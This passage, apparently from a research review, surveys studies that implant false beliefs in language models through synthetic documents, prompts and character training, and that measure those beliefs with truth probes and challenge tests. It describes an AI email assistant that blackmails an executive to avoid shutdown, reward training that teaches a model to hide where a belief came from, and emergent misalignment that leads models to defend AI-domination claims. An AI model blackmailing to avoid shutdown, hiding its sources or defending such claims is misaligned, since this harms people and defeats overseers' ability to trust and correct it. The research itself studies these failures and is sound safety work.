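| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
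| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The cake fact counts as egregious. On downstream tasks, such as writing the oven code, both the prompted models and the SDF models usually acted on the false fact, though less often when it was egregious. Both also used it in Fermi estimates and in reasoning about its consequences. The directly edited models mostly didn't. For events after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime, the unmodified model often agreed with the false version too, since it had no reason to expect the true one. High scores on these events are therefore weak evidence about the method.

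The prompted and SDF models responded differently when the false facts were challenged. One test added a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Given this instruction, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, while the SDF model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the facts, belief fell only slightly in SDF models and substantially in prompted ones.

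In the debates, prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models tended to argue back with details from their documents. The debates are weaker evidence than the first-principles test because some of the opposing arguments were poor. In the Kansas debate, the challenger told the prompted model that supporters who had campaigned on "reasonable restrictions" were unlikely to have introduced a six-week ban immediately. The model eventually admitted that its account was "problematic", but a model that gives in to a weak argument may only be deferring to the user.

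In a further test, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then gave it a reason to stop by putting it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It dropped subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff much more often than the SDF models did. This is fairly good evidence that the SDF models were not just pretending.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) was less effective at implanting egregiously false facts. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to the false answer before SDF predicted much of the variation in SDF's success, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

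Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. It rarely changed its judgment of whether a fact was true partway through. They suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe, so future models might do better.

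Contrary evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often gave up the false fact. But the unmodified model also accepted false accounts from the same search tool, at a comparable rate for most kinds of fact. So the reversal doesn't show that the SDF models had retained the truth all along.

### Prompted facts look true to a standard probe

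For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on layer 35 of the altered Llama model. They trained it on 200 right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday categories, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, and applied it to questions about the implanted fact. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

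By this measure, prompting worked about as well as SDF, and facts from both methods usually passed unless they were egregious. But the prompted models gave up many of the same facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues' results for prompting are therefore a strong reason not to infer genuine belief from a standard probe alone, although they write in a post summarising the work that a high error rate on a truth probe suggests it.

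One explanation is that a convincing prompt does change what the model represents as true, but only until something in the context contradicts it. The first-principles instruction would then reverse the change. Consistent with this, when Slocum and colleagues repeated the probe test with that instruction, the readings fell further for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

The probe may instead have detected compliance. It read the answer in the assistant's turn, and when the prompt states a false fact, the false answer is the expected one. Von Klinski and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes nearly reversed when the true answer broke an instruction. Compliance would also explain the drop under scrutiny, since the model is then instructed to stop going along with what it was taught. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

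The probe also gave more moderate readings for the implanted facts when the false claims appeared in ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice ones. It was less reliable in the chat format, where it made many errors on the unmodified model. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly found no comparable movement for prompted historical characters, perhaps because their prompts named a character without arguing for particular claims.

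### Adversarial probes

Researchers train a standard probe only on ordinary facts. They train an adversarial probe on implanted facts as well, to find any direction that separates the false ones from real knowledge. The adversarial probe is a much harder test for an implanted fact to pass.

Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted true facts are an important control because, without them, the probe could score well just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

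The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including nearly all the egregious and subtle ones. It missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the training data, the probe caught more of the events before the cutoff but still missed all of those after it. The model had learned nothing about those later events that could contradict the false version, which may explain why the probe missed them.

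A model can represent a fact differently from other facts and still believe it, just as a person may remember which facts they learned last week and which at school, and believe both. To see what the adversarial probe was detecting, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can try to label. Some of the features concerned false statements and conspiracy theories, as we would expect if the model represented the implanted facts as false. Others concerned hypothetical scenarios, or how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting a quirk of the writing.

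A miss by the adversarial probe means that training a linear probe on 59 topics produced no direction that also worked on the remaining one. This doesn't prove belief either, but it is more informative than a pass on the standard probe, since prompted facts usually pass that probe too.

### Learning a fact and learning to pretend

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the worry that SDF might only teach a model to play someone who believes the fact. It also notes that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as checking whether a model holds any other belief.

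Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend, using chats in which the system prompt listed the false facts, labelled them false, and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suggest that training changed how the model role-plays without changing its ordinary answers. SDF models kept asserting their facts with no such prompt, so SDF must do something different. This experiment doesn't rule out that SDF gave the model a new default character who believes the facts.

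Labelling the documents as false had much less effect than the instruction to pretend. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned from them.

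In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that training models on documents that flag a claim as false made the models believe it. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Claims labelled as fictional had the same effect, and models trained on chats flagged as malicious sometimes adopted the malicious behaviour. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the claim is represented as true. A model can learn to represent the claim together with its negation, but that solution is unstable under further training.

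SDF can also change beliefs other than the one it targets. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion weights extended an implanted fact to related beliefs but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion weights kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always extend the new fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, while models each trained with SDF on a single fact gave it 0.343. SDF left their confidence in real things about the same.

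### One model that accepts any fact in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that believes any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. Each training example put a fact in the tag and followed it with a document that presupposed the fact. With enough different facts, the model might learn the rule that whatever appears in the tag is true and apply it to facts it has never seen.

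They also trained the model with true facts in the tag, so that it wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They trained it to behave normally the rest of the time by including ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact.

Their measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate of Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Part of this rise reflects a change in whether the model names its source. In a separate test, the original model went along with 30% of tagged facts, but only 8% of responses did so without naming the source.

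Those unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose with training, from about 0.16 to about 0.6. Results were more discouraging for a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the model was mostly following the tag.

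Their Jacobian lens measure counts the falsity words among the lens's ten top-ranked words at each layer. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one, which is almost no difference. Fitting a new lens to the trained model gave the same result, so the old lens probably had not stopped working.

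The trained model still gave up many of these facts under pressure. In the push-back test, the user tells the model twice that reliable sources contradict it. The trained model held the false fact through both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single fact resisted push-back better. The lens reading also didn't predict which facts the trained model would hold (the rank correlation was 0.03). As with the standard truth probe, finding no internal sign of rejection did not show that a belief was robust.

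The training may have taught the model to stop checking statements in its system prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the lens count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The low counts could occur because the trained models accept such statements or because they no longer evaluate them.

### Training against the measure

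After the document training, the model still sometimes explained that its prompt had supplied the fact. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded responses for acting on the fact without ever naming the tag or system prompt as the source.

This training raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate, and a model can earn the reward by hiding the source without believing the fact any more than before. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. They used different questions for the main tests, but this helps only partly because a habit of not mentioning the source can carry over to new questions.

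Some of their early attempts show the danger. In one run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0. In another version, the researchers found that 17% of the responses that satisfied the reward did not show genuine belief.

The reward didn't use the lens or the push-back test, so both are somewhat more independent checks. After reinforcement learning, the model held the fact through both rebuttals in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. That suggests robustness improved modestly, and much less than the belief rate alone might imply. The lens also became more informative, in that facts with higher counts of falsity words were now less likely to survive the rebuttals.

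Sutradhar and Roger also put goals in the tag, using the 27B model after reinforcement learning. In their scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The model blackmailed him in 11 of 60 runs when it was given no goal, in 23 when a system prompt included an instruction to put results above ethics, and in 14 when the tag stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant. The samples are small, but the model seems to have responded more to the goal as an instruction than as a fact about itself.

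## Role-played characters compared across prompting, fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Telling a model that it is Charles Darwin commits it to a set of Victorian errors without arguing for any of them. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether models come to represent such errors as true, or at least stand by them. They compared four ways of giving a model a character with a fifth intervention, training on harmful advice, which doesn't name a character.

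### Historical characters and their beliefs

To test whether a model has taken on a character's beliefs, a researcher has to know what those beliefs are. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that nobody really knows what Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, is supposed to think is true. It is much easier to say what people believed in 1882, and models reliably know which of those beliefs turned out to be wrong. The researchers sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. These are examples for Darwin:

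| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims, which are all false and cover similar topics. A model that had become more tolerant of falsehoods should score both kinds higher. A model that had moved towards Darwin's view of the world should score the aether claim higher, but not the claim about the Sun's orbit.

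Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each character. For the era-believed set, it was told to write claims that were mainstream at the time, about half of them from the character's own field. The label therefore means that an educated person of the period would probably have accepted the claim, though there may be no record that the character did.

The main results cover 15 characters. Ten are real people, including Herodotus, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. The persona experiments mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and were repeated on Qwen 3 8B. The harmful training experiments added a third model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

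### Five interventions

The system prompt gives the character's name, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Darwin's prompt, for example, excludes knowledge of DNA. In-context learning instead uses up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 300 questions in each character's voice. The questions include whether people can truly change and what smell brings back memories, which Darwin answers by recalling the forests of Brazil. This training probably teaches a character's voice and biography more than scientific views such as a theory of light.

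Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the models had adopted the characters. It found that Llama took on the identity in 100% of answers with the system prompt and 98.4% after SFT. It also rated how well the answers fitted the character's worldview on a scale from 0 to 100, and SFT scored 86.8, compared with 59.0 for the system prompt. With 32 facts in context, the model took on the identity in only 50.4% of answers. It adopted famous characters in 80% to 100% of answers but never adopted some obscure ones, so weak effects from in-context learning may partly come from characters that the model failed to identify.

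The harmful training produces emergent misalignment (EM), which is broad harmful behaviour learned from a narrow set of harmful examples, here mainly bad medical advice. Before training, none of the three models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Afterwards, Llama gave them 6% of the time, Qwen 3 8B 10% and Qwen 2.5 14B 12.6%.

An EM model has no historical period, so the researchers tested it on other claims, in 13 categories of 200 statement pairs each. In most pairs, one statement was true or morally sound and the other was its false or malicious counterpart. The researchers call two of the categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible for them, the historical-evil group. The rest include conspiracy theories, betrayal of friends, AI systems seizing power and some harmless controls.

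### Open Character Training

The fourth way of giving a model a character is Open Character Training (OCT). AI companies train the character of their assistants but disclose few details about how. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open method. It starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. For example, one statement for a humorous assistant is that it is not afraid to tease gently.

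In the next stage, a teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer, $y_c$, to its own, $y_r$. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

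$\pi$ is the probability the student now gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the student close to the original model. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely relative to the student's own. Because the student never sees the constitution, it learns to show the character without being asked.

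The student then writes more training data itself. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts that ask it to reflect on its character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. One Llama model, trained to be nonchalant, wrote in its biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides in character. Training ends with supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts.

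Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. To measure the change, they offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the model's answer. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the models had converged on similar characters. They also report that the trained characters withstood attempts to break the role better than characters produced by a system prompt or by steering activations.

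When Sturgeon and colleagues used OCT to give models historical characters, the training differed from their SFT in content as well as amount. OCT has the model write at length about what it believes, which the 300 everyday questions used for SFT seldom require.

### Probe readings and answers under challenge

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted their behavioural tests from the belief-depth tests of Slocum and colleagues. In one test, they inserted a claim into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the model's response as defending the claim only if it explicitly restated or defended it, so hedging scored the same as retracting. In another test, the user asked a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the claim is true.

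These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Intervention | Claims scored by the probe | Calibrated lift | Defended under challenge | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Era-believed | +0.05 | 14% | 36% |
| OCT | Era-believed | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| EM | Historical-evil | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After SFT, era-believed claims scored an average of 0.43 on the calibrated scale, and era-true claims scored 0.86. SFT had raised the era-believed average by 0.05, so it was about 0.38 before SFT, already well above the score for ordinary falsehoods. The probe evidently gives plausible errors, such as the aether, higher scores than statements that put a city in the wrong country.

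Emergent misalignment moved historical-evil claims more than a quarter of the way from the mean for false claims to the mean for true claims, but not past the midpoint. The models' behaviour changed more sharply. Before the harmful training, they defended at most 3% of the false claims in any category.

The OCT characters defended their claims slightly more often than the EM model did, but with less than half the lift. OCT therefore looks about equal to EM on the challenge test alone, but closer to SFT on the probe alone. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that EM changes underlying beliefs, as does OCT on the larger model, while simpler role-play mostly changes what the model says.

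The SFT and EM lifts in the table come from different layers, which weakens the comparison. SFT's +0.05 comes from layer 30, where the probe failed on chat-formatted text, and the EM figure comes from layer 56, where it worked well.

A further experiment gives a fairer comparison because it reads both models at layer 56. The researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for emergent misalignment (EM). With 4,000 examples, the lift was −0.03 for Lovelace and +0.18 for EM. With 7,049 examples, the lifts were +0.17 and +0.44, and the Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, against 45.8% for the EM model. EM had the larger lift at both training sizes, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference, though the persona's lift is no longer negligible with 7,049 examples.

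The probe result was less clear on Qwen 3 8B. With 4,000 examples, the lift was +0.07 for Lovelace and +0.03 for EM, a difference the researchers consider noise. The EM model still defended its claims four times as often as Lovelace.

The Lovelace model, trained with SFT, had a lift of +0.17, compared with an average of +0.12 for OCT. Yet it gave up nearly every claim when challenged, while the OCT characters defended most of theirs. Something in OCT's data or preference training seems to make a model stand by its claims, and having more examples of in-character answers probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the Lovelace result comes from a single character.

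### The protection gap

Although SFT, prompts and in-context facts barely raised the era's beliefs on the calibrated scale, they did treat these beliefs differently from other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues measure this with a protection gap:

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta_{\text{era-believed}} - \Delta_{\text{era-false}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in a category's average probe score. At Llama's layer 30, the changes were:

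| | System prompt | 32 facts in context | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| Protection gap | +0.97 | +0.88 | +1.60 |

Every score fell, including those of true statements. "Protection" here means only that scores for the era's beliefs fell least. The gap was positive for all 15 characters under each method, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that a model had come to represent the aether as real.

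These figures are raw probe scores. Their size depends on the layer and on how the probe was fitted, so a gap of +1.60 can't be read as an effect 32 times as large as a lift of +0.05. When the researchers rescaled the SFT gap using the original model's scores for era-true and era-false claims, the gap was +0.08 on Llama and +0.03 on Qwen.

The order of the methods also changes with the layer. At Llama's layer 56, SFT (+0.93) was only slightly ahead of the system prompt (+0.86). An anonymous conference submission of the study, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), used layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B for its main results, where the order was reversed, with gaps of +2.56 for in-context facts, +2.07 for the system prompt and +0.55 for SFT. The gap seems to hold across the later layers, but the evidence that fine-tuning protects more than prompting is much weaker.

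OCT's rank depends on the probe. At layer 56 of Llama, the original model's probe gave OCT a raw gap of +0.56, smaller than the gaps for SFT and the system prompt. On Qwen, the original model's probe gave calibrated gaps of +0.050 for OCT and +0.089 for SFT, but probes retrained on the altered models reversed the order, giving +0.089 for OCT and +0.047 for SFT.

Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the frozen readings understate OCT's gap because training changed their scale. On Llama, OCT's calibrated gap was +0.04 with the frozen probe and +0.20 with a retrained one. When they kept the original truth direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model, the gap rose to +0.39 and was positive for every character.

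The researchers also tested whether the retrained probe had merely learned to recognise period topics, by removing from the activations the direction that separates era-believed from era-false claims. After the removal, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. This is good evidence that OCT moved something along the truth direction, but weaker evidence that OCT moved it further than SFT did, because the researchers describe these checks only for OCT and EM.

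A model that had fully adopted Darwin's worldview should also represent continental drift as less true than before. Prompts, in-context facts and SFT did not make the models represent such claims as significantly less true. OCT did, more clearly on Llama than on Qwen, where only 10 of 15 characters showed the effect with a retrained probe. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the two kinds of falsehood, because the claims the era rejected were not matched by topic to the ones it accepted.

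### Controls

A long context might change probe readings whatever it contains. To test this, the researchers replaced the facts about a character's life with general facts of the same length. On Llama, this still produced a protection gap of about +0.35. Using 32 facts from the lives of the other 14 characters produced a gap of +0.67, compared with +0.88 for the character's own facts.

About three-quarters of the effect on Llama therefore appeared without the character's own biography. Perhaps any historical biography makes older beliefs slightly more acceptable to the model. On Qwen, only the character's own facts gave a positive gap.

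After SFT, the characters' retractions depended on the content of the claim, so they were not simply a polite response to any objection. When Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the challenge with true claims that each character would have accepted, the models after SFT defended 64.9% of them, against 14.3% of the era's false beliefs. With every persona method, the models almost never defended topic-matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

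In the same control, models with emergent misalignment defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths. After harmful training, Llama defended 55% of the falsehoods but only 35% of the truths, and Qwen 3 8B defended 43% and 21%. These models were therefore not just more likely to defend any claim. Unmodified models showed the usual pattern and defended truths more readily.

The researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code instead of medical advice. Denial of historical atrocities again rose most, by 0.23, compared with 0.41 after the medical training. We would expect a smaller increase because the code-trained model gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time. But claims in favour of AI domination fell by 0.36 and claims in favour of betrayal by 0.31, which doesn't fit a general shift towards evil.

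Increasing the amount of harmful training data raised the lift on Llama's historical-evil claims from +0.21 with 4,000 medical examples to +0.28 with 7,049. A model trained on three harmful datasets reached +0.51 and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. Some of the increase is hard to interpret because the harmless control claims also rose in the most heavily trained models.

Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, while supervised fine-tuning left it nearly unchanged. Llama's lift for historical denial rose from +0.29 to +0.48 when the researchers used the original model's probe and scale throughout, so refitting the probe had not created the effect.

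### Links between the probe and behaviour

If the probe measures something like belief, models should be more likely to defend claims with higher scores. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this on 1,800 era-believed statements in the SFT models. The average correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it was 0.21. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the mean and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

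Some claims may get higher scores and stronger defences just because they are more plausible. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the change in each statement's score, and the correlation fell to 0.15. The link is real but weak, since a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in what the models defended. An auditor could not use a probe score to predict how a model will respond about any one claim.

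For EM there was no such link within categories (correlation −0.05). The researchers suggest that the test was limited because lift varied little within categories and mostly between them. But even across the 13 categories, lift was not significantly correlated with defence, and its correlation with consistent reasoning was about zero. The EM models defended claims about AI domination at high rates even though the lift for these claims was small or negative (+0.12 on Llama, +0.03 on Qwen 2.5 14B and −0.10 on Qwen 3 8B).

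They also defended false claims in the harmless categories, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany." On Llama, these claims had a lift of only +0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the behavioural test measures a model's commitment to what it has already asserted, rather than misaligned belief in particular.

That commitment might come from playing a character. A model trained on confident bad advice could have learned to act as an adviser who is wrong and won't admit it. Such a character would stand by falsehoods more than truths, regardless of what the model represents about Paris. The probe readings for atrocities are harder to explain this way, since they rose much more than those for ordinary falsehoods.

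### Different claims and different prompts

The main comparison is between claims about Victorian science and claims about atrocities, which differ in more than who would believe them. Praise for Stalin mixes fact with moral judgement, so a truth probe trained on facts about cities could be responding to approval or tone as well as truth. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the claims would require scoring the same statements in both kinds of model. The Lovelace experiment matches the training but still uses different claims.

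*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests that harmful beliefs might make a slightly better test, because a model may refuse to role-play them. This test is poorly suited to emergently misaligned models, because their training has made them more willing to say harmful things.

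The models also differed in their prompts, since the SFT models still had their character's system prompt and the EM models had no assigned character. The prompt may have helped the SFT models treat Darwin as a role. It may also have sustained beliefs that would disappear without it. The results therefore don't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggests that whether a model acts on a belief can depend on the prompt even after training has permanently changed its weights. Researchers trained a model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model acted as though it believed the claim only when its system prompt called it Qwen3.

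Character training may have a similar weakness. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested characters created by preference training followed by SFT. Changing the prompt format reduced character expression by at least 30 points in every case tested, though most characters stayed well above chance. The high rate at which OCT characters defend their claims may therefore depend on the prompt format.

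### Four versions of Voldemort

Berczi, Kim and colleagues released *Personascope*, a set of behavioural tests for personas, in June 2026. They used Voldemort because they were studying conduct and didn't need a list of his factual beliefs. They mainly tested GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model whose activations outside researchers can't read.

Each persona gets a score from 0 to 1 on two measures. Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD) covers whether the model gives the character's name, denies being an AI and keeps the role when told to step out of it. Value Drift (VD) mostly covers harmful behavior, such as refusing fewer dangerous requests or giving misaligned answers to moral questions. It also covers inventing in-character reasons for knowing things the character couldn't know, such as a modern programming language.

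The researchers made four versions of Voldemort:

| Method | PAD | VD |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to special tags in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The in-context version, the system-prompted version and both fine-tuned versions of the model introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the in-context version refused. Both fine-tuned versions gave advice, and the system-prompted version gave it in Voldemort's voice. A model's answer to "Who are you?" is therefore a weak predictor of its other behavior.

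The two-sentence system prompt scored higher than training on both measures. Three rewordings also gave PAD scores above 0.9, and using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge changed the PAD scores by at most 0.01. But when Berczi and colleagues cut the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", PAD was 0.85 and VD only 0.18, so most of the drift in values came from the instruction to answer in character. The system prompt probably scored highest partly because GPT-4.1 is good at following instructions.

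Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to turn into Voldemort than Llama 3.3 70B. Under the system prompt, Claude's PAD was 0.35 and Llama's was 0.96. Claude rarely refused the questions about identity, but it often answered them in its usual assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is a likely explanation, although their tests can't separate the effect of that training from other differences between the models.

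A reader of the post doubted that a prompt could match fine-tuning, because Maiya and colleagues had found that trained characters hold up better under adversarial prompts. The reader asked whether larger models follow system prompts better. This could partly explain the difference, because Maiya and colleagues used much smaller models. The training also differed, and Berczi and colleagues did not test OCT.

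Results from *Personascope* depend heavily on the wording of its questions. A tag-trained Voldemort stepped out of character and described itself as subordinate to the assistant 80% of the time when a leading question invited it to, but never when the question was open. The paper uses the open versions for its main scores. Most configurations other than the four Voldemorts have eight samples per question.

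The two studies can rank the same methods differently because they measure different things. *Personascope* ranks the system prompt above fine-tuning, whereas the probe study finds little internal change under either and, at some layers, a larger protection gap after fine-tuning. PAD measures whether the model keeps saying that it is the character. In the probe study, the model playing Darwin kept saying it was Darwin but gave up the claim that the aether exists. That response would get a high PAD score but count as a failure to defend the claim.

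VD wouldn't detect a change in factual beliefs either. Berczi and colleagues included Marie Curie as a harmless comparison, and models adopted her persona deeply with almost no value drift. A model that had truly come to believe the physics of Curie's time would score about the same, because believing outdated physics doesn't make it more harmful.

Neither PAD nor VD measures whether a change lasts. A Voldemort persona created by a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed, however firmly the model plays him while it is there. In a comment, Berczi describes in-context learning as "largely role-play", in which models infer that the user wants them to take on a character and try to work out which one. Berczi suggests that this may differ from fine-tuning in whether the model is aware of playing a character.

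## How a conversation shifts what a model represents as true

A conversation can reverse a model's truth readings, whereas telling the model that it is Darwin barely changes them. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's readings turn by turn through conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers about the conversation's topic as truer than right ones, though its readings for unrelated facts had hardly changed.

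### Yes/no questions and the margin score

Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions are unrelated to the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions are about its subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. This balanced the answers so that a probe couldn't do well just by favouring "No".

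The researchers added each question to the end of a conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and read the activations at the answer. The probe therefore scores both answers, regardless of which one the model would give. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

To summarise the readings, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

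Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. To use invented numbers, if the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means wrong answers score higher overall, though not necessarily on every question.

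Like AUC, the margin doesn't change when a context raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. This is useful because one of the conversations pushed all answers somewhat towards "false".

### Opposite day

In the first experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script then has the model answer two questions wrongly, saying for instance that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. Before the announcement, the probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly. The announcement weakened the separation, and the two examples reversed it. The separation also reversed for a second probe, trained on yes/no questions about ethics, and in Qwen 3 14B, though with more noise in that model.

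The probe had probably learned which answer the model is supposed to give, as some of Jayabahu's probes did in the game with allies and rivals. This is a more likely explanation than Gemma now believing the Earth to be larger than the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues therefore made the probe more robust by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to its training data, still labelled by their real answers. They used this version in their later experiments.

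### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma answered the questions correctly at these rates:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
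|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The robust probe's readings changed along with the answers. In both conversations, the margin for topic questions fell below zero, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers about its own identity were less stable than its answers about science, perhaps because the chakra script has the assistant claim to be a god.

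The chakra result is the more convincing of the two because whether a language model has experiences is disputed. A "wrong" answer to that question is one that differs from what the researchers took to be factual.

The stable generic readings are an important control because even irrelevant text can change a truth probe's readings. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models. Text that supported or contradicted a statement moved its reading, as it should, but irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect. If the length of the chakra conversation alone had thrown the probe off, the readings on the generic questions should have shifted too.

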